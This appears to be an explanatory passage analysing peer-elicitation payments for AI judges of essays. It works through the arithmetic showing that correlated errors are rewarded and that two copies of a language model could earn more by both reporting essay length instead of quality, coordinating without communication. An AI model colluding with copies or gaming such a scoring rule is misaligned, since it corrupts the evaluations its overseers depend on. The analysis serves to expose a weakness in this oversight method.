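Suppose two judges decide whether essays are good, half of the essays are good, and each judge is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on the same essay 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Their judgments of two different essays match 50% of the time, and each judge earns the difference, 0.18. A judge that calls every essay good matches the other judge half of the time in both comparisons, so it earns nothing. This rule is better than paying agents for being close to the group's median.

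The payment depends on agreement having no source other than the truth, and a common error is such a source. If the two judges' errors have a correlation of r, they agree on the same essay 0.68 + 0.32r of the time, and each earns

0.18 + 0.32r.

Kohli measured an average r of 0.39 among nine model judges. At that value, the payment is 0.30, and about two fifths of it comes from shared mistakes. Two copies of a model that always give identical answers earn 0.50. They would earn the same if they were right only half of the time, as long as they called half of the essays good.

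Peer elicitation can also give the most accurate judge the lowest payment, because that judge does not share the others' mistakes. If a third judge is more accurate than the two identical copies, at 85%, and makes its errors independently of theirs, it agrees with each copy 71% of the time and earns 0.21. Each copy earns 0.50 when paired with the other copy and 0.21 when paired with the third judge, an average of about 0.36.

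Judges could even earn more by ignoring quality altogether. If half of the essays are long and length is unrelated to quality, two judges that both report length agree every time and earn 0.50 instead of 0.18. A judge that goes back to honest judgments while the other still reports length gains nothing, because their reports would then match only by chance. People would need some way to settle on length, but two copies of a language model may both choose it without communicating.

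More elaborate versions measure informativeness by mutual information, which also works for numerical estimates, but they have the same problem. The identical copies' reports share one bit of information per essay, while the reports of two independent judges that are each right 80% of the time share about 0.1 bits. Checking a random sample of the answers against the truth, as in audited pivot scoring, would expose this kind of agreement, but only where someone can establish the truth.
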